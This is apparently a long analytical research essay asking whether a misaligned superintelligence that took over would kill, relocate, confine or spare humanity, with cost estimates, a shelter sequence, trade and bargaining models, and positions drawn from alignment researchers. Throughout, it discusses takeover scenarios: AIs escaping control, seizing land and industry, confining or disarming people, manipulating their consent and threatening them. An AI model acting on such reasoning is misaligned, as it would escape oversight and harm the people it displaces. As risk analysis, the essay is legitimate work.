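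Keeping people alive takes far less energy than keeping Earth sunlit. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. But this counts only the energy in their food. If crops turn 1 percent of the light they receive into food, which is generous, growing that much food takes 80,000 gigawatts of light. Lamps that turn half their electricity into light would need 160,000 gigawatts, roughly eight times humanity's current energy use. An AI might find a better way to make food, but it would also have to supply air, water, cooling and repairs, much of which the biosphere now provides. One of Yudkowsky's commenters writes that once an AI is taking Earth apart, oxygen and food become "complex expensive artifacts".

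Shelters would be a heavy burden for an AI with an industry the size of today's, but trivial for one that could draw on the Sun's output. Even 160,000 gigawatts is about a thousandth of the sunlight that would pass through Yudkowsky's gap.

### Why delay costs more than land

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing people. A trillionth of humanity's present resources is about $100 a year. He thinks that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat as a by-product of rapid industrialisation, and that this is both more important and easier to believe than the Dyson sphere. He estimates that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by "more like a month than a year", and thinks that people who expect extremely fast AI progress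 should expect a delay of hours or days. He calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error by comparison.

Greenblatt reaches a similar figure. He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, so the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

A rough calculation shows why both of them measure the AI's losses in time instead of land. Suppose the AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, or 10²⁰ stars. Letting people keep the Sun forever would mean giving up one of them. But the most distant galaxies move out of reach while the AI waits. If the reachable region would disappear over roughly ten billion years, a year's delay loses one part in ten billion, or ten billion stars, and a month's delay loses about 800 million.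 This is why Greenblatt can say that the AI would lose almost nothing by giving people a whole star, compared with what it would lose from the delay.

Christiano limits this claim to patient AIs that do not prefer resources close to Earth. The exceptions he mentions are AIs that discount the future heavily and AIs that want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. The second kind would compete with people for land.

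### The shelter sequence

Greenblatt ranks three ways of sparing people by what they would cost the AI. Preserving Earth is the most expensive, though probably still under a billionth of its resources. Keeping people physically alive without preserving Earth is cheaper, and keeping them only as uploads is cheapest, perhaps around a trillionth. He describes how the AI could do the second of these without giving up a fast start on Earth:

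1. It expands its industry on Earth at full speed until it can build shelters for everyone.
2. It builds the shelters and stocks them.
3. It gathers people into them, and pauses any activity that would kill those still outside.
4. It finishes expanding, whatever this does to the oceans and the air, and improves the shelters as it grows richer.

Greenblatt expects that moving people would delay the AI by less than a month if growth is fast, because it would lose only the time it takes to gather them. He thinks leaving Earth intact and doing more of the growth in space would delay it by less than three years, and probably less than one.

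Uploading people would not let the AI skip gathering them, since it would still have to reach and scan them before they died. Greenblatt therefore expects the two delays to be comparable. One commenter doubts this, pointing out that storing scans without running them would take far fewer resources than looking after living people for generations. That saving is real, but Greenblatt thinks upkeep is a small part of what the AI would give up. Guarding the shelters would not add much either. Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, argues in a comment on Soares's post that even several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with people's bodies.

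Greenblatt doesn't calculate whether the sequence would work, but a rough estimate based on heat suggests that it could. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20,000 gigawatts, and Earth absorbs about 120 million gigawatts of sunlight. An industry sixty times the size of today's would add heat equal to 1 percent of that sunlight, enough to eventually warm the planet by roughly 2 degrees Celsius. Reaching that size takes about six doublings, while growing everyone's food under lamps takes about eight times today's energy use, or three doublings. The AI could therefore power the shelters about three doublings before its waste heat became a serious problem outdoors. If its industry doubled every month, it would have three months to build and fill the shelters without pausing growth. If it doubled every week, it would have three weeks and would probably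 need to pause. Smoke, chemicals and the demand for water could make some places unlivable much sooner.

Gathering everyone in a month means moving about 270 million people a day, roughly twenty times as many as the world's airlines carry. An AI in that much of a hurry would build shelters close to where people already live and bring them in by road, rather than fly everyone to a distant desert. So the need to avoid delay counts against the guess that an AI would push people into regions it has less use for, at least at first. It could move them again once its industry was large enough, and would have to if it went on to take Earth apart.

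### Are the delays really cheap?

One critic of Greenblatt accepts that the share is tiny but objects that a billionth of a billion galaxies is still a galaxy, and that an AI with only a slight preference for human survival would rather have the galaxy than spare people. Greenblatt agrees that some AIs would choose this way, but the kind he has in mind would give up a small share of its resources however many it had. On the figures above, a one-month delay for shelters would lose the AI 800 million stars, and a one-year delay to spare Earth would lose it ten billion. An AI that cares about the number of stars rather than the share might refuse both delays, but it is more likely to accept the one for shelters.

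Another commenter thinks Greenblatt underestimates the head start that Earth offers. An AI that wanted to leave Earth mostly functional would have to begin on the Moon and then Mercury, where delays are harder to avoid. Greenblatt answers with the shelter sequence, since an AI that uses shelters can also use Earth. But this does not answer the objection for an AI that wants to spare Earth, and for that case he gives only his estimate of less than three years.

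As a rough estimate from the heat figures, an AI that spares Earth has to stop growing there after about six doublings. If it instead moved everyone into shelters, it could continue for nearly seven more, until its waste heat was a hundred times greater and matched the sunlight that Earth absorbs. To spare Earth, it would have to do those further doublings in space, where each may take longer.

| Extra time per doubling in space | Delay from sparing Earth |
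|---|---|
| One week | About seven weeks |
| One month | About seven months |
| Six months | About three and a half years |

Greenblatt's estimate of under a year holds if working in space adds no more than about seven weeks to each doubling. This is plausible for an AI that can launch equipment from an economy sixty times the size of ours, but nobody has shown it. If space is much harder to industrialise than Earth, the commenter is right, and sparing Earth would delay the AI several times longer than Greenblatt estimates.

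### When shelters beat sparing Earth

In the middle row of the table, if gathering people takes one month, shelters save the AI six months compared with sparing Earth. For a patient AI, that is worth about one part in twenty billion of what it could eventually have. If it cares only about people's survival, however strongly, it will choose shelters, provided they are as safe as Earth. If it would also give up one part in ten billion so that people could keep their homes and the living world around them, it will leave Earth alone. A patient AI would therefore choose shelters mostly because it cared about the wrong thing. One that cared weakly about everything people value might well spare Earth, because it would give up so little by doing so.

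This changes if the AI is impatient. Suppose it wants as much industry as possible by a fixed date, and its industry doubles every month. Delaying one month to build shelters would halve the industry it has by that date, and delaying seven months to spare Earth would leave it with less than 1 percent of what it could have had. It would almost never spare Earth, and it would build shelters only if it cared a great deal about keeping people alive. Competition with other AIs could give even a patient AI the same reason to hurry.

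An AI that stops growing early has no reason to put everyone in shelters, but it may still need a lot of land. If it ran on solar farms like those above, ten times today's energy use would take about 20 million square kilometres, more than the area of Russia. It could clear whole regions and still leave people plenty of open country to live in, so the inhabitants of the river plain would be more likely to end up on other land than in a shelter. Sixty times today's use would take about four-fifths of all the land on Earth, so an AI that relied on solar power and did not build at sea or in orbit would run short of land before heat became a problem.

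## Values that would lead an AI to move people rather than kill or leave them

A patient AI would give up so little by moving people that even a weak motive could be enough. But the AI must mind people's deaths (W in the inequality above) much more than it minds displacing them (D). Few of the motives writers have proposed meet this condition alone, though some pairs do.

### Concern for survival and nothing else

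The simplest motive that could lead an AI to move people rather than kill or leave them is a weak preference for people now alive to stay alive, with no concern for where they live or what they agreed to. It is unclear whether training would produce this motive.

Christiano makes the best-known case that training could produce some concern for people. He made it in the comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, and *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024) reprints the exchange with later replies. He starts with humans, the only intelligent minds anyone has observed. He thinks they would collectively spend well over a millionth of their resources on what weaker creatures want, although evolution was not designed to make them kind. AI developers, by contrast, train their systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems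 for seeming kind. Tiny amounts of kindness also take so few resources that there is hardly any selection pressure against them.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from a long list of accidents that AIs won't share. For instance, early humans needed to trade favours and used empathy to predict one another. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness in other minds more likely, because if ten separate causes each add a little, other minds will probably have some causes of their own. The one counterargument he finds compelling is that evolution shaped humans while they were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness were a serious handicap in training, the AI would eventually lose it.

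Even if Christiano is right, it doesn't follow that an AI would relocate people. By kindness he means caring about what existing weak agents want, and most people don't want strangers to remove them from their homes. Human writers condemn eviction and exile as well as killing, so an AI that learned its scruples from their writing would probably learn some against all three. For it to choose relocation, something would have to weaken its scruples against eviction and exile. Safety training might do this if developers penalised plans that kill people much more consistently than plans that rehouse them, but that is only a guess.

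An AI could also move people without having such a narrow value. It might care about both their lives and their homes but be willing to give up only enough resources to save their lives. It would then move them with some regret.

### What a slight concern would buy

One of Greenblatt's critics objects that an AI could value people slightly and still spend nothing on them, if it values other uses of its resources more. The critic compares this to a shopper who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and who spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples.

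A little algebra shows what is at stake. Let *N* be the number of galaxies the AI could reach, *s* the share it loses by sparing people, and *v* the value it places on people, measured in galaxies. If its values simply add up, it spares people only when

v > sN.

Suppose an AI could hold *N* galaxies and would give up a fraction *s* of them by sparing people. If it values every galaxy equally and *s* is a billionth, it will spare people only if it values them more than one galaxy when *N* is a billion, or more than a thousand galaxies when *N* is a trillion. The same affection for people therefore counts for less as the AI gains galaxies. If its satisfaction instead grows with the logarithm of the number of galaxies it holds, sparing people reduces that satisfaction by −ln(1 − *s*), which is almost exactly *s*, however large *N* is. An AI that gives people a weight of two billionths would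 then spare them in a universe of any size.

The critic thinks Greenblatt must be assuming either diminishing returns of this kind or a taste for variety. Greenblatt says he is assuming neither. He has in mind an AI that accepts small losses in the decisions it actually faces, as people do. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, because they object to doing that to people who are already there, and a larger gain doesn't weaken the objection. He accepts that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would have no reason to favour the humans already using some of it.

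Greenblatt and the critic disagree about what kind of mind training produces. The critic says fixed-share caring is a good description of people and of minds that work like a parliament of competing parts, but a poor description of a generic agent trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Neither has direct evidence about superintelligent systems, but Greenblatt's examples show that such caring exists and doesn't require an odd utility function.

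The critic also argues that an AI's answer to a quick question may overstate how likely it is to follow through. Suppose the AI picks "preserve Earth" one time in ten. If preserving Earth takes five steps and the AI chooses afresh at each step with the same odds, it will succeed once in 100,000 attempts. Resettlement would also take many steps, and a single lapse would be enough to kill people. But an AI that reconsidered every decision at every step could hardly run an industrial expansion either, so the example probably exaggerates the problem.

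Competition could also eliminate an AI's slight concern for people. One contributor to the 2024 discussion expects AIs to build successors, and expects those best at seizing resources to become more numerous. Slight concern for people could then disappear before the AIs learn to coordinate. Greenblatt answers that an AI which mostly cares about long-run power can do whatever the competition requires and act on its concern for people later. He concedes that in an all-out race, an AI that gave people only a millionth or a billionth of its concern might not be able to spare the resources for shelters.

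### Would it keep these particular people?

Soares and Yudkowsky expect an AI's weak concern for humanity to end up directed at something other than the people now alive. On the *If Anyone Builds It* page, they argue that an AI's preferences would distort one another. People who want to preserve nature would probably still do something about mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would likewise want to change some things about it.

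Soares says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all fish, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understand friendship. He thinks a thing is at risk whenever the AI prefers a nearby alternative. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, suggests that an AI's concern might settle on an idealised human. He speculates that for a language model, this could be a mind far better than ours at producing internet text.

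On the river plain, such an AI might kill the inhabitants, clear the land, and fill a pleasant habitat elsewhere with beings modelled on them. From a distance this would look like relocation. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says he does not count replacing humanity with an optimised facsimile as sparing it.

Christiano replies that most people trying to be kind to a creature would try something else if they found that it regarded their help as murder. Soares worries about a less obvious failure, in which creatures with inconsistent preferences endorse every step but end up with an outcome they would never have chosen. Christiano answers that an AI can avoid killing people without working out their ideal preferences, because ordinary ideas such as autonomy and self-determination are enough.

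Habryka doubts those ideas would survive much reflection. People once thought they owed things to gods, and stopped when they no longer believed in them. "Respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" might seem just as confused to a superintelligence. Greenblatt points out that this seems to imply that humans who thought for long enough would choose to end the human race, which he finds implausible. He might himself accept being replaced by something better, but he expects most people would still want to preserve those who object to ceasing to exist.

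After the exchange, Soares was somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them than that it would kill them. He said the argument supported this to a threshold of at least 1 in 1,000. He also mentioned an AI that wrecks civilisation by "bounding us" and then giving people power before they have the wisdom to use it. Christiano's argument about replacement seems stronger, because what people write about kindness is mostly about helping particular individuals. But his reply gives less reason to expect that people would keep their homes, since an AI can keep exactly the same people and still decide that they should live elsewhere.

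### Respect for wishes and boundaries

An AI with the kindness Christiano describes would ask the people living on the plain what they wanted, and many would say to stay. If it cared enough to give up using the land, it would leave them alone. But it might also influence their answer. One of Greenblatt's commenters imagines an AI that manoeuvres people into choosing between death, a modest physical life and a far richer life as uploads. Most would choose to become uploads, and the commenter calls their consent ambiguous at best. Similarly, the AI could let the wells on the plain run dry and then offer everyone a house by the sea, which would satisfy their stated preferences without respecting their autonomy.

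Another version of the argument relies on respect for boundaries instead of preferences. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* expects AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect the boundaries of any being whose interests count morally. This would stop an AI from violating the boundaries of existing humans, but would not lead it to create humans if there were none. It would apply equally to a species of octopus people. The commenter adds that early AIs with such norms would build successors that kept to them, even where this meant leaving resources unused.

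Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to these debates, describes the limiting case as strict non-intervention, in which the AI treats people and their surroundings as one closed system and lets it run. The AI then protects the surroundings too, but that may not keep people on the plain. Nesov describes the system as a computation, and the commenter allows that humanity might get only a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence. An AI that draws the boundary around people and their way of life can still move them to another place or into a computer, so the inhabitants stay at home only if the boundary is around the plain itself.

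### People as specimens

Chakrabarti (2025) wrote an open letter to future AIs, adapted from a 2023 letter by James Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander Miller. The letter gives many reasons for sparing humanity. One is that an AI may later discover a use for people. Another is that humanity is an actual case of an advanced species produced by evolution, so data about it could help an AI that met another such species.

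These reasons are instrumental, but an AI could also come to value human specimens in themselves. Humans seem to have come to enjoy some useful strategies, such as finding things out, for their own sake. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest on the *If Anyone Builds It* page that an AI could similarly acquire drives a bit like curiosity and conservationism. They say such an AI might keep a version of humanity edited to its taste, but they think AIs are unlikely to keep happy humans, even in a terrarium.

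An AI that valued humans the way a collector values specimens would not need to keep all eight billion. A few thousand people, fewer than one in a million of those alive, could probably keep the species going. The AI would relocate those few with great care, but this motive would not protect anyone else.

It might also split the few people it keeps into separate groups. *Living with AGI* describes people surviving as closely managed pets or "biological insurance", and its author accepts in a later comment that a superintelligence would be more likely to consider distributed clusters of people with limited autonomy. Separate clusters make sense as insurance because a single epidemic could not then kill everyone.

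Chakrabarti argues for keeping far more people, because the rare individuals who produce startling ideas depend on a civilisation that billions of others sustain. He also asks the AI to spare the biosphere, because restoring it later could take more resources than preserving it now, and people brought back to life would be less inclined to trust the AI. His argument about numbers is most persuasive to an AI that wants to study a working civilisation, with its cities, markets and languages in use. It would be less persuasive to an AI that wanted only to preserve the species, or thought a detailed recording was just as good.

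### Ideals that go wrong

An AI could also move people because it thought the move would be good for them, or for something else it had learned to value. Suppose an AI has learned to value people's safety more than they do. It might move the inhabitants of a river plain to higher ground to protect them from floods, even if it had no use for the land. In the inequality, D is negative for this AI because it counts the move as a benefit.

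Training could miss such a fault. Soares and Yudkowsky point out that an AI's values can produce humane behaviour in training but stop doing so later, when it has many more options. A chatbot that puts too much weight on safety can advise someone to move house but can't relocate a city, so its developers would see only a cautious assistant.

Ideals about nature could also lead an AI to move people. An AI that took conservation too far might clear people out of a valley so that its wetlands could recover. Greenblatt's critic lists other odd preferences about Earth, such as making it beautiful, making everyone on it law-abiding or saving its ecosystem. He asks why, if small motivations can lead an AI to spare people, these could not lead it to kill everyone. Greenblatt accepts that such motives are possible, but notes that the AI could keep people alive with few resources even while doing something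 that destroyed Earth. His reply suggests relocation, because an AI with a strong ideal for a place and a slight concern for its inhabitants would have a reason to remove them and a reason not to kill them.

Human moral reasoning contains another risk. People often justify putting their own interests above those of animals by citing human intelligence or the richness of human experience. An AI that learned this principle, rather than the conclusion that humans come first, might rank more capable minds above humans and give those minds the plain. It could do so without disliking the inhabitants, and might move them elsewhere before the work began, as a considerate developer moves wildlife off a building site.

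### Attachment to a place

In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. This preference is about a place, not people. It makes G large and leaves W and D unchanged, so on its own it leads to killing. If the AI also cares slightly about people's survival, it leads to relocation. Plentiful resources in space don't change this, because the AI doesn't regard them as a substitute for Earth. People would have to leave the planet or live in whatever part of it the AI could spare.

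One way training might give an AI such an attachment is by teaching it to seek high scores. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* names some form of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate for an unintended motive. Such an AI might want only a high score from a grader, which its developers could easily arrange. If it wanted that score on one particular machine, it might want to guard the building and clear the streets around it. Hundreds of households might have to leave, but probably not millions, unless the AI kept enlarging the cleared zone for small gains in its own safety.

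### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that doesn't care about people might still keep them if someone else would give it something in return. In the most literal version, the AI stores or shelters people until it meets an alien civilisation that values them, then trades them. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* asks why aliens would be more likely than the AI to want a human zoo, and suggests that there may be many kinds of aliens, of which only a few need to care.

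*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate. Suppose humans beyond the AI's reach, perhaps in another branch of a quantum multiverse, have built AI safely and want humans elsewhere to survive. They work out what a misaligned AI would want, and give it some of that in their own territory only if they conclude that it would spare people. The AI works this out and spares people to qualify. In the version Chakrabarti describes, the distant humans learn what such AIs want by creating many of them.

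Two related reasons to spare humans do not depend on a bargain. The first is *evidential cooperation*, in which an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose, so sparing the weak makes it expect better treatment for whatever it values. The second is that the AI may be in a simulation. Christiano suggests in the same comment thread that humans could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that cannot rule this out has a reason to treat humans kindly. In *AI creation and the cosmic host*, Bostrom describes powers that might exist and have their own wishes, including galactic civilisations, simulators, other superintelligences and divine beings.

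Greenblatt expects that an AI would care slightly about humans, and he attributes perhaps 60 percent of that expectation to some kind of trade and 40 percent to intrinsic concern, though he is unsure of the split. He says distant humans may have better uses for their resources, but it could be enough if a few of them offered a little. Habryka notes in the 2024 discussion that the acausal version of the trade argument is somewhat circular, because humans have nothing to offer unless they had some chance of solving alignment. Soares finds sales to aliens plausible but doubts they are as likely as Greenblatt thinks, and he has called evidential cooperation "mumbojumbo". These trade arguments all depend on the AI's decision theory, which nobody can predict.

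If the payment does arrive, what happens to people depends on who is paying. Suppose storing scans of people's brains costs the AI 1 unit, keeping people in shelters costs 4, and leaving them at home costs 9. These costs are invented, as are the payments in this table.

| What the customer values | Pays for scans, shelters, homes | AI's profit on each | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any preserved mind | 5, 5, 5 | 4, 1, −4 | Store scans |
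| Living bodies | 0, 12, 12 | −1, 8, 3 | Shelter people |
| People living as they wish | 0, 12, 30 | −1, 8, 21 | Leave them at home |

Relocation is the best option only in the middle row, where the customer insists on living people and doesn't mind how they live. One of Greenblatt's commenters makes a similar point: anyone who would pay extra for people to be alive rather than in storage probably also cares about their standard of living. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would take little more of the AI's resources than keeping uploads, so a small extra payment might be enough to get them shelters. That makes shelters a more plausible alternative to storage, but it doesn't explain why a customer who cared about people would be content with shelters. Chakrabarti adds that aliens who had picked up Earth's radio signals might be able to tell that the humans they were shown were remnants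 of a destroyed civilisation, and would trust the AI less as a result.

### Separation as an end in itself

In most of these cases the AI separates people to get land, keep a specimen safe or collect a payment, but an AI that disliked people might want the separation itself. Christiano lists dislike among the reasons an AI might have for killing people. An AI with a milder dislike might not mind that people exist but not want them around, in which case it would send them away and guard the border even if their land was useless to it. The dislike would have to be strong enough to justify the effort but weaker than some scruple against killing. Greenblatt, discussing motives to kill, thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably end up with something less specific than a strong preference about the condition of the humans now alive. This applies equally to a wish to banish them.

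Strict non-intervention could also lead to segregation. If the AI counts any contact with people as interference, it has to keep its machines out of human areas, and perhaps keep people inside them. People would stay in their homes, behind a border they could never cross. The AI would want this only if it thought that talking to people violated their boundaries but fencing them in did not. A population that valued its isolation might ask for this, but most people would not.

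*If Anyone Builds It* gives the only one of these examples in which the AI separates people from each other for their own sake. The AI keeps them apart so that they cannot kill one another, then grants each person wishes within a fixed energy budget, and all but the most cautious ruin their minds or their lives. An AI would do this only if it valued physical safety above company, family and consent, and had not noticed, or did not care, that solitude harms people too.

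## People as rivals: security, bargaining and prices

An AI that had no use for the land people live on might still have a reason to control them. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares points out that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, which might stand a chance against the first even if people alone would not. He thinks it would be easier for the first AI to kill everyone than to build all its infrastructure to withstand whatever people made next.

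### Four ways to prevent a rival

| Response | What the AI has to do | What happens to people's homes |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | Overcome resistance once | Nobody is left to live in them |
| Confine | Move people to places without advanced computers, or fence them in, and guard the boundary | Many people lose them |
| Disarm | Seize chip factories, data centres and existing chips, and prevent replacements | Most people keep them |
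| Watch | Put sensors and guards among people, and stop anyone who starts building a rival | People keep them but lose their privacy |

Soares compares only the first and last of these. In a footnote, he argues that killing people sounds much easier than monitoring them, because they would keep trying to get around the monitors. Shulman replies that several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy. He adds that the guards could also run the human habitat and its technical systems, and that they would be copies of AIs and robots in use everywhere else. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity far below one in a billion by spending far less than a trillionth of its resources.

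Soares may be right that killing is easier, but this settles the question only for an AI that doesn't mind killing. An AI that minds a little would spare people only if its guards were close to perfect. For example, an AI that would give up at most a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive would kill them to avoid a two-in-a-trillion chance of losing everything. Christiano's figure of one in a billion doesn't show that such an AI would kill, because it refers to "being seriously inconvenienced", which is much milder than losing everything.

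### What moving people adds

If an AI already watches every person individually, moving people does little for its security. A guard assigned to one person can do the same job wherever that person lives. Moving people would help if the AI watched land instead of individuals. At the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometre, eight billion people would fit into about 6 million square kilometres, less than 5 percent of the land outside Antarctica. If that area were a circle, its border would be about 9,000 km long, which is much easier to patrol than all the land where people live now.

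A border keeps people away from equipment on the other side, but it doesn't stop them from building a computer on their own side. The AI would still have to remove the equipment there, and if it can do that, it can disarm people where they already live. Moving them also gives them a reason to fight, at a time when they are gathered in large groups.

A patient AI might still think the move worthwhile. On the earlier figures, the month it takes to gather everyone into shelters would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion of what it could eventually reach. If moving people reduced its chance of losing everything by more than that, the AI would gain overall. But it could also put the month's effort into more guards, and since a mature AI society could provide guards easily, moving people would have to be better than adding guards too.

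Security is a better reason to relocate a few people than to relocate everyone. An AI might move the engineers who know how to build its successor, or the people who live around a chip factory. Everyone else could stay where they live but be cut off from advanced technology, which is a form of segregation.

### Weak AIs and AIs at war

All this assumes the AI has robots to spare. An AI that had just escaped human control would have few guards, so it would have a stronger reason to confine people, but it couldn't move them in large numbers. Greenblatt and Christiano both think weakness could make an AI more likely to kill, and Christiano adds that a weak AI might make threats and carry them out.

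A weak AI could move people only with human help. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein suggests that AIs could acquire a state by winning a civil war in a country with weak institutions. They would then govern a population, perhaps through human officials and soldiers, and could order removals as human governments have. An AI that depended on those officials would find it hard to evict people in general, because the officials would have homes and relatives too. It would be more likely to evict groups that its allies already disliked.

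In a war between AIs, even a short delay would put an AI at a serious disadvantage. Suppose two equal AIs are dividing up the solar system and each one's industry doubles every week. If one pauses for a week to move people out of the way, it ends up half the size of the other, and its share of the total drops from a half to a third. An AI that went a few days faster than the others could gain a great deal, even though the AIs as a group would hardly gain anything if they all sped up. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

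Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the winner would soon have time to move people carefully, but it would also no longer need human allies. Another commenter on his post thinks there could well be several competing groups of AIs, but expects them to cooperate in disempowering humans.

### Negotiating a border

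If neither people nor AIs can impose their will on the other, they may agree to divide the land. Goldstein analyses this possibility for AIs that have roughly human-level power, reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's. He uses the *bargaining model of war*, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995.

In the model, two sides compete for resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, side A has a chance *p* of winning everything, but the war destroys a share *d* of it. The expected results are:

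- p(1 − d) for side A
- (1 − p)(1 − d) for side B

These add up to 1 − d, so some peaceful division always leaves both sides better off than war. A will accept any share above p(1 − d), and B will let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). (The paper gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d), but that is the smallest share B would accept for itself.)

Suppose an AI and a human government dispute 100 equally valuable, inhabited districts. The AI has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of the land's value. On average, the AI can expect fighting to yield the equivalent of 48 districts, and the government can expect 32. Both sides therefore prefer any border that gives the AI between 48 and 68 districts to war.

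So a peace treaty would put the people in at least 48 districts under the AI's control. The AI might let them stay, but it might not want potential saboteurs around its power stations, and their government might not want to leave them behind as hostages. If the two sides agreed on an exchange, anyone who refused to leave would be relocated by force under a treaty their own government had signed.

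The terms get worse for people as the AI grows stronger:

| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed by war | Districts the AI gets | Districts left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 48 to 68 | 32 to 52 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 to 91 | 9 to 19 |
| 99% | 2% | 97 to 99 | 1 to 3 |

If the districts together covered all the land outside Antarctica, eight billion people living as densely as Bangladeshis would need nearly five districts. In the last row, a bargain that both sides prefer to war would not leave enough room for everyone. Goldstein doesn't apply the model to AIs far stronger than people, and compares that case to humans stepping on anthills.

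### Why the two sides might fight anyway

One reason the two sides might fight is that they disagree about who would win. If war would destroy a fifth of the land's value, they can still reach a bargain as long as their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by less than 25 percentage points. Suppose the AI puts its chance at 90 percent and the people put the AI's chance at 40 percent. The AI then insists on at least 72 of the 100 districts and the people insist on at least 48, so no division satisfies both.

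Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common. Benchmarks don't measure how well an AI would fight, and people and AIs have never fought a war. Each side also has private information about its strength and a reason to bluff. Some people might assume that AIs will always be docile and so put their chance of victory at 100 percent. An AI could demonstrate what it can do, but a convincing demonstration might cause serious harm or show people what to defend against.

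A second reason is that the balance of power can shift. Suppose the AI will move from the first row of the table to the second within a year and stay there, and both sides care about the next eleven years. People then do better by fighting now, because they can expect the equivalent of 32 districts a year, or 352 over the whole period. If they make peace, the AI could leave them all 100 districts this year, but they could hold at most 19 in each of the ten years after that, for a total of 290.

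A permanent border that left people 40 districts would be better for both sides than war. Over the eleven years, people would get 440 district-years, and the AI would get 660 instead of an expected 528. But a year later, the AI could get the equivalent of 81 districts a year by fighting, compared with 60 by respecting the border. People can foresee this, so they have no reason to believe the AI's promise to keep the border. Limits on how fast AIs improve, which Goldstein recommends, would make a border easier to keep.

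Land can also cause the shift in power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. The river plain could have the same effect, because an AI that used it for more power stations and computing centres would be harder to defeat in the next dispute. People might therefore refuse to give up the plain, even in return for better farmland elsewhere.

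The two sides also need a boundary that both can recognise without much discussion. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious points of agreement *focal points*. Rivers and coastlines work well because crossing one is harder to excuse than making a small advance along a road. If an AI and a government chose a river as their border, people on the wrong bank might have to move even if the AI had little use for their land.

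Goldstein thinks AIs and people may lack good focal points, because AIs may have no territory of their own and many of their data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests that creating a physical state for AIs, for example in Antarctica, might help. Almost nobody would have to move, since Antarctica has no permanent human population. But an AI whose computers are in cities has some protection there, because people cannot easily attack it without killing one another. It might refuse to leave, and might not want the residents to leave either.

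### Would misaligned AIs compromise?

Matthew Barnett of Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments for AI, was more optimistic. In an April 2024 forum discussion of *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, he argued that conflicting values are not enough to cause a war. Economists routinely assume that strangers want entirely different things, yet their models rarely predict fighting, because trade usually involves smaller losses. He also noted that many people would expect genetically enhanced humans or uploads to trade with ordinary humans, even after becoming far more powerful than them.

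A comment thread between Barnett and another forum contributor, Wei Dai, partly inspired Goldstein's paper, according to *Will AI and humanity go to war*, a post introducing the paper. Barnett's critics make some of the same objections as the paper. They point out that economists disagree about why wars happen, and that people have no obvious way to check whether an AI will honour a settlement once it is stronger. Barnett answers that people are also irrational and still spend most of their time at peace. He accepts that war is plausible, but not that it is the default. He also expects most conflicts to be between mixed groups of AIs and people, in which case some people on the plain might have AI allies who wanted them to stay.

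Even without a war, a promise might not protect people. One critic expects that people who made peace would probably lose their property before long, either all at once or gradually through scams, persuasion and blackmail. By then, people would consume a lot and produce little, and societies have often dispossessed or killed groups in that position.

Barnett is probably right that conflicting goals alone don't make war likely. But even under the settlement he favours, people may have to leave land they now live on. If they are the weaker side, even a very bad settlement can be better for them than fighting.

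### If the AI moves instead

In some settlements the AI leaves and people stay, as in Moravec's scheme. One argument for expecting this is that species with conflicting interests often cooperate, avoid each other or ignore each other. For example, a diver who sees a jellyfish swims away, because that is easier than killing every jellyfish in the sea. Greater capability wouldn't necessarily change this, since it would make it easier for an AI to avoid people as well as to kill them. The AI might move to deserts, the seabed or space, and leave inhabited land alone.

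The comparison depends on which species one looks at. Jellyfish do well partly because people have little use for the open sea. People do want land covered by rainforest, and many species there have lost their habitat though hardly anyone wished them harm. An AI in the desert would still gain from the plain, and as Soares argues, it can use both. It would need another reason to leave the plain alone, such as the losses it would suffer in a fight or concern for the inhabitants. Those losses would shrink as the AI grew stronger, so avoidance could end the same way as a treaty.

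An AI might also decide not to stay away from people for security reasons. Unsupervised people could build a rival AI, so it would probably leave guards behind or take away their advanced computers first. People would then keep their homes but would no longer be free to build whatever they liked.

### When people cannot afford to stay

People could also lose their land without any AI planning it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies serve people fairly well largely because they depend on human workers and customers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up around 60 percent of GDP, and consumer spending around 70 percent. If AIs do the work instead, workers lose most of that pay. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that don't.

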